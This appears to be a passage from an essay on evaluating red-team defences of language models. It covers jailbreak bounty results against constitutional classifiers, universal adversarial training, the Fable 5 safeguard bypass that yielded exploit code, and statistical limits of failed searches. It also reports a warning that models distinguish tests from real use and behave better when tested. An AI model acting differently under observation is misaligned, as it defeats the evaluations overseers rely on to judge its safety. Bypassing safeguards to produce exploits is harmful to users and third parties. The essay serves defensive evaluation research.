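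Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Participants extracted some harmful information, but no one found a method that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later tested four versions of the system with eight questions each. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

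| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are small. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would reveal at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. The results are encouraging, but they do not show how much safer the final version is.

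The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but its search missed some. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

A team that looks only for universal jailbreaks can also miss attacks that each work on a few goals. None of the ten methods that work on Model 3 would count as a high-risk vulnerability, but someone who tried them all could achieve any goal. A person who needs many answers could use a different method for each. That takes more work than a single universal jailbreak, so the objective is still useful for measuring the attacker's effort.

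The average success rate per attempt also doesn't determine how often a persistent attacker succeeds. Anthropic reports that the first generation of classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If 4.4% is the average chance per attempt, the success rate after 50 independent attempts per goal could be anywhere from 4.4% to 89%. It would be 4.4% if attempts always succeeded on 4.4% of goals and never on the rest, and 89% if every goal had the same chance.

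### Whether protection carries over

Protection against every tailored attack also covers shared attacks of the same size, but a model protected against shared attacks can still be vulnerable to tailored ones, as Mummadi and colleagues showed in their street-scene experiment.

*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports a more encouraging result on CIFAR-10. The method keeps a single disturbance throughout training. At each step, it adjusts the classifier to resist the disturbance, then adjusts the disturbance to raise the average loss on a batch of images. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained in four ways. The tailored attack took 20 steps on each image.

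| Training | Unaltered images | Shared attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| One-step attack on each image | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step attack on each image | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Shared disturbance | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Training on a shared disturbance gave 17.21% accuracy against tailored attacks, compared with 0% for training on one-step per-image attacks, which took similar compute. Some protection carried over, but this does not show that a shared adversary prepares a classifier better for tailored attacks. The one-step classifier had 95.2% accuracy against other one-step attacks, so it had learned to defeat a weak search without becoming robust to a stronger one. Search quality also mattered for shared disturbances, as accuracy against tailored attacks fell to 2.57% when Shafahi and colleagues changed the rule for updating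 the disturbance. The seven-step method gave much better protection than the one-step and shared methods, but took about four times as much compute.

Recent evidence suggests that protecting language models against fixed attacks doesn't fully protect them against adaptive ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the models on 7,826 harmful goals with four families of automated attack, and had three other models check every apparent success. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. The adaptive attacks differed from the fixed ones in the number of attempts and in how closely they fitted each goal, so the study does not isolate the effect of the adversary level. It also compares attacks on finished models, whereas Shafahi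 and colleagues compared ways of training.

A dispute in June 2026 also showed that a model can resist universal jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to narrow ones. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

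Anthropic suspended access to both models for all users. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good reason to think that this bypass added little danger, although the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the same kind of comparison could show that another narrow bypass was very dangerous.

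Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in which breadth is one of four factors. The others are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how easily the attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, no matter how many tasks it works on. Reviewers can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if a single output is dangerous enough, which brings the scale closer to a worst-goal objective weighted by harm.

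### What a failed search shows

A red team that finds nothing has learned something, but how much depends on how it searched. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, begins with a fixed list of prompts. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, the limit is 0.57%. A failure rate just below this would still produce about 57,000 failures in ten million similar requests.

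A clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so the developer learns almost nothing about which rate is correct.

Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 and the results within each family have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 153 independent prompts by Kaur's formula. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, but attackers can choose other kinds.

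If an expert on an adaptive red team sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the prompts are not independent. A second trial would require a fresh start by someone who does not know what the first expert found. By this rule, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system amount to far fewer trials.

How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model is acceptable depends on how often the campaign would have succeeded against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. The table starts from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe and uses Kaur's illustrative success rates.

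| Campaign breaks an unsafe model | Campaign breaks an acceptable model | Independent failed campaigns | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 12% |

All the campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models, but five failures of the less selective campaign are slightly weaker evidence than a single failure of the more selective one. Attack success therefore does not measure how informative a red team is. Successes also become less informative when attempts are unlimited. After 5,000 attempts per goal, the team is almost certain to succeed against either the 1% model or the 0.1% model, so a success does not show which one it is testing.

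A developer needs a model with a known weakness to estimate the first column, and must measure how often the campaign finds that weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The second column is harder to estimate because the developer must already know that some model is acceptable.

These estimates may also not hold for a model that recognises tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a failed campaign is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

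A reproducible success, by contrast, shows that the model can fail in that way, even if the team does not know how often. For a rare and catastrophic failure, one confirmed example can be worth more than a long list of harmless answers.

### Testing which objective predicts harm

To settle which objective best predicts harm, researchers would have to compare scores from before release with the harm that occurred afterwards. Red teams would need to record the goal, method, answer and judgement for every attempt, so that researchers could calculate all four objectives from the same data. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records were not detailed enough. After release, independent reviewers would count confirmed harmful uses of each model by type of harm. The most useful objective would be the one that best predicted these counts for models and types of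 harm that researchers had not used to choose it.

Real traffic would also show how many attackers of each type there are. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse each of the three models in the opening example. If 990 ask once and ten make 392 attempts each, we would expect about 20 people to succeed with Model 1, 100 with Model 2 and 10 with Model 3. If half ask once and half make 392 attempts each, the numbers are about 495, 100 and 500. The ranking could therefore reverse depending on how many attempts people make before giving up. Researchers would also need to know how quickly published methods spread and how many people use them successfully.

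Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks. AI companies hold much of the relevant data, but their records are biased because an attack that gets past the safeguards may also get past the monitoring. Reviewers would therefore need to check reports of harm from outside the companies and random samples of ordinary traffic. They would also have to account for safeguards that changed after release, since acting on a warning could prevent the predicted harm.

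Different patterns of misuse would favour different objectives. If misuse rose sharply across many goals after someone published a method, the best single method would be the best predictor of misuse. If most cases involved people working alone on one aim, best-of-K would predict better, with K based on how many attempts people make. If a few goals caused nearly all the serious damage, developers would have reason to use a worst-goal measure weighted by severity.

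Catastrophic misuse should be too rare for this kind of comparison, so researchers could instead ask volunteers to complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task, using models with different red-team scores. Some volunteers would work alone, while others would receive a published method. The researchers could then measure which score best predicts how many people finish the whole task, including the steps the model cannot help with.
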